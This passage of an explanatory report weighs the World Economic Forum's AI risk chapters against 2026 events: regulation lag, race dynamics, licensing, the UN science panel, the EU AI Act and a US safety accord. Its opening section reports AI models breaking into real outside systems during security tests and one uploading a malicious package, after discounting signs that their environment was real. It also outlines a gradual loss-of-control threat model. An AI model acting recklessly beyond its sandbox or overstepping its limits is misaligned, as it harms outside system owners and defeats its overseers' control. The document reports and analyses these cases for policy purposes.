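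In its main version of that threat, companies and governments hand over one task after another to AI agents (systems that carry out work on their own), robots and automated infrastructure. Each decision may be sensible, but people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The Forum also described a faster route, in which developers use AI agents to build better agents. The companies could then stop understanding their own systems, and progress could speed up just when regulators needed more time.

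Incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about control, though of a different kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

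People made the first mistake in these cases, and a model has a reasonable excuse for attacking systems it believes are part of an exercise. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

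These incidents are good evidence that AI can do harm nobody intended, a claim the 2024 chapter made almost in passing. They are much weaker evidence for the gradual loss of control described in the 2026 edition. The models were carrying out assigned tasks in the wrong place, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they were trying to gain power or avoid being shut down. Readers of the Forum's argument should worry that the barrier between the test and the real world failed at companies that specialise in this technology, and that the models carried on despite clues that it had failed.

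## Competition among developers and states, and how to govern it

In the Global Risks Report 2024, the World Economic Forum doubted that governments would control AI in time to prevent these harms. It warned that commercial incentives and "tech wars" driven by national security could outpace attempts at regulation. Companies make money by releasing products early, and governments that see AI as a source of power don't want to fall behind their rivals.

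### Why rules fall behind

The Forum used the term "pacing problem" for the gap between the speed of the technology and the speed of lawmaking. Legislators need years to agree on a rule, and by then developers have moved on. The "black box problem" makes this worse. Nobody fully understands how advanced models reach their answers, so it is hard to specify what a safe model would look like. The Forum said regulators had mostly preferred to encourage innovation rather than apply the precautionary principle, which calls for prudence while a danger is uncertain.

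The European Union's AI Act illustrates the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed it in 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The EU published the law in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, seven years after the proposal. The delay had one benefit, because a law passed quickly in 2021 might not have covered the models that now cause the most concern. The pacing problem is therefore a better reason to write rules that regulators can update than to pass rules quickly.

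Suppose two competing companies each have a new model, and both would prefer to test it for three more months. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Neither can trust the other to wait, so both release early. A law that applied to both would solve the problem, but a government that slows its own companies may let another country take the lead. The Forum describes a related difficulty in its chapter on responses. Every country benefits when one of them reduces a global risk, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

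The strength of the commercial pressure depends on who bears the losses from a failure. A company that expects to lose customers or lawsuits after a dangerous release has its own reasons to test first. Those reasons are much weaker if the harm falls mainly on strangers.

The Forum's evidence that profit was taking priority was that responsible-AI teams, which look for harms such as bias and misuse, were among the first cut when technology companies laid off staff. This evidence is weak, because the Forum cited only a news report and an opinion article in the Financial Times, both from spring 2023, and gave no numbers. Companies can also cut a team and move its safety work to others. Still, a company that expected regulators to punish it for neglecting this work would probably have made its cuts elsewhere.

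The Forum also expected technology companies to have too much influence on the rules, because so many organisations depend on their products. An episode in 2026 fits this prediction. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most powerful models before release, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. The original draft called for up to 90 days of access, and the companies pushed for 14. The final figure was 30, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The companies clearly had influence, but the result may still have been reasonable, because 90 days is a long time in this industry and a delay also holds back tools that people use to defend their systems.

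### National security and the idea of a race

The Forum's survey evidence about governments comes from its 2023 Executive Opinion Survey. The Forum asked business leaders in 113 economies to name three objectives that guided their country's innovation and industrial policy, and three challenges that should guide it. For both questions, they chose from the same seven options, including economic growth, the green transition, public health and national security.

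National security ranked first among current objectives in 28 economies. In 19 of them, including the United Kingdom, Italy and Türkiye, business leaders wanted it to have a lower priority. In the other nine, including the United States and Pakistan, they wanted it to stay first. Leaders in eight more economies, such as Malaysia and Bangladesh, wanted it to become the top priority.

If the seven options had been equally popular, each would have come first in about 16 economies. The actual count of 28 is well above that, but it is only a quarter of the total and is weak evidence of a race in AI. The question covered industrial policy in general, so a government that subsidised ammunition factories could count. The answers record what executives believed about policy, and one year of answers can't show a trend. A government can also want secure supplies of chips without caring who builds the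 best model, whereas in a race at least two governments speed up in response to each other. The presence of the United States among the 28 matters more than the count, because a race between two leading countries would be dangerous even if the other 111 had no interest in it.

Official policy is better evidence, and recent US policy is close to what the Forum feared. On his first day back in office, Trump scrapped a Biden administration order on AI oversight. In July 2025 his administration published a plan to maintain US global leadership in AI. Separate orders sped up data centre construction and promoted exports of American AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

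Security concerns later pushed US policy the other way. CGTN (2026) reported that in May 2026 the government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, a change from its earlier hands-off approach. The June order followed concerns about Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The Forum's argument covers why a government that treats AI as a weapon would build it quickly, but not why it would also check what its companies are about to release.

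### The remedies respondents chose

Survey respondents picked up to three approaches that they thought had the most potential to reduce each risk over ten years. The answers for the AI risk and for technological power concentration were quite different:

| Approach | AI risk | Technological power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Public awareness and education | 58% | 26% |
| National and local regulations | 54% | 46% |
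| Research and development | 51% | 47% |
| Global treaties and agreements | 48% | 50% |
| Multistakeholder engagement | 46% | 46% |
| Corporate strategies | 17% | 29% |
| Financial instruments | 10% | 14% |
| Treaties among smaller groups of countries | 10% | 24% |
| Development assistance | 6% | 16% |

The Forum asked this question only of people who had rated a risk 6 or 7, so the AI column leaves out everyone who thought the danger was moderate. It represents at most about 670 people. With a group that size, a share near 50% can easily be off by four points, which makes the ranking of regulation, research and treaties uncertain.

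The shares for AI add up to 300%, so nearly every respondent chose the maximum of three approaches. Because of that limit, a low share doesn't mean that respondents thought an approach was useless. The survey's examples of corporate strategies also included social initiatives and resilient supply chains, so someone who wanted companies to test their models more carefully might not have realised that this option covered it.

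The popularity of public education makes sense if respondents were thinking of misinformation, one of their main concerns, because people who know what AI can fake are harder to fool. Education does much less to stop a criminal from using a model to break into a hospital's computers, and nothing to stop an early-warning system from wrongly identifying a test as an attack. The Forum classed education partly as a local measure, meaning one that prepares a community for a risk but does little to reduce it elsewhere.

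### What the proposals would do

The chapter lists more specific proposals, most of them already in circulation in 2023. The Forum didn't rank them or work out the details. The main ones for companies are these:

| Proposal | How it would work | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and licensing | Developers of the most powerful models report them to a regulator, or need its permission to release them | Regulators have to decide which models are powerful enough to count |
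| Tiered access to computing power | Customers who want more computing power have to pass stricter checks | Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power |
| Watermarks and provenance records | Developers put a detectable mark in AI-generated content or attach a record of its origin | People who build tools for deception can leave the mark out |
| Know-your-customer checks | Sellers of computing power or AI services verify who is buying, as banks do | Criminals can use false identities or run a model on their own machines |
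| Mandatory incident disclosure | Companies report serious failures so that regulators and competitors can learn from them | A company has to notice the failure first |
| Audits and certification | Independent experts check models and safety controls against a standard | Experts have to agree on the standard |

None of these measures would be enough alone, but they apply at different stages. Customer checks might stop a criminal before he gets access to a model, and disclosure helps after something has gone wrong.

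The Forum discussed a proposal for governments to create an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It would establish what scientists agree on, and could also keep a database of incidents and a register of important AI systems. The Forum wanted powers with the most dangerous capabilities to agree with each other not to use them.

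### Would licensing protect the big companies?

The Forum itself raised the objection that licensing could improve oversight of advanced AI and still entrench the companies that already dominate the industry. Applying for a licence takes lawyers, test results and months of waiting, which cost a start-up a far larger share of its budget than they cost Google. Regulators are also short of technical staff, so they are likely to ask established companies what a safe model looks like, and those companies will probably describe something close to what they already do.

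Supporters of licensing can reply that it needs to cover only the most powerful models. Companies that can afford the chips to train one can also afford to get a licence, and businesses that build apps on someone else's model wouldn't need one. The Forum's own analysis supports this reply, because newcomers already face several large barriers and a licence would add only a small one. The argument is weaker for developers who give their models away, because they may have no sales to cover the cost.

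Governments could also ask less of small companies. In 2026 the EU simplified the AI Act's obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. This is fairer to start-ups, but even a company with 20 employees can release a dangerous model. Exempting developers based on what their models can do would be safer than exempting them based on their size.

The United States doesn't license AI models, yet its large companies have still had an advantage. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that in August 2026 the White House decided to keep its framework for vetting advanced models private, so that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) that smaller developers were unhappy about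 this. Start-ups can't prepare for a test if its details are kept from them.

The objection is a good reason to publish the criteria, set a high threshold and give the regulator its own experts, but not to reject licensing, because informal arrangements can favour the same companies with less scrutiny. A few large developers are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones, but their dominance is a separate risk on the Forum's list, so a trade-off remains.

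### An IPCC for AI

The proposal for a scientific body has made the most progress. Thirty countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. A group of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published it in January 2025, and an update followed that October.

The United Nations then set up a permanent version, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Forum had warned that such a body would need balanced representation and would have to work faster than the IPCC. The panel did well on both counts. Its members come from all five UN regional groups, and they released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months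 after their term began, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

Political support for the panel is less complete. The vote to appoint its members was 117 to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, 2026). The panel's assessments can be useful without American approval, but many of the leading developers are based in the United States. The panel also can't make anyone act on its findings. It found that companies carry out many safety assessments of their own technology, and *AI explained*, from the UN information service UNRIC, reports that the panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. An annual report falls well short of the incident database and register of AI systems that the Forum also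 discussed.

### The EU AI Act

In 2024 the Forum noted that governments and technology companies were putting pressure on the AI Act. The EU passed the law but has delayed its most demanding part, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, to manage risks, check data and ensure human oversight. The EU moved the main deadline for these duties back 16 months to 2 December 2027, and another to August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

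Other parts are already in force. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI. On the same day, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The 2026 amendments also widened the restrictions on harmful uses, such as sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented.

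Supporters of the amendments talked about "protecting Europe's competitiveness", which is fairly good evidence that economic competition can slow regulation. But the amendments changed only the starting date of the duties for high-risk systems, not the duties themselves. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time.

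### Voluntary promises in the United States

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI agreed to four layers of control, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems.
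2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

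The audits are the closest the United States has come to one of the Forum's proposals, and the first layer responds to the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026. But the companies choose their own auditors and write the minimum standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, so the companies can abandon it, although doing so publicly would be embarrassing. All six companies are American, so the accord does nothing to reassure a government worried about Chinese developers, or a Chinese government worried about American ones.

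The United States has used voluntary commitments before, and 16 companies had made them to the Biden administration by July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). The executive order that built on those commitments lasted only until the next president took office. The new accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, which would make them harder to discard.

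Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public gives some reason to think that companies can restrain themselves even in a fiercely competitive market. CGTN reported that Anthropic held the model back because of its ability to expose security weaknesses. The Forum had asked developers to show this kind of restraint when releasing new models. But Anthropic made the decision voluntarily, and even the framework that the government set up in June is voluntary. A company with less money or a weaker position might have chosen differently.

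### Restraint between powers

Agreements on military AI are much harder to reach. In November 2023 a UN committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, but China, India, Israel and Russia were among the countries that abstained or voted against it. A treaty without such countries would not cover some of the armed forces where limits are most needed.

There has been a little more agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This is a form of mutual restraint, but an easy one, because neither government has an obvious wish to hand the decision to a machine. It was also a statement rather than a treaty, and it included no inspections. Such a commitment would be harder to verify than a limit on the number of missiles, because inspectors would struggle to establish how much a general relies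 on software when deciding whether to launch.
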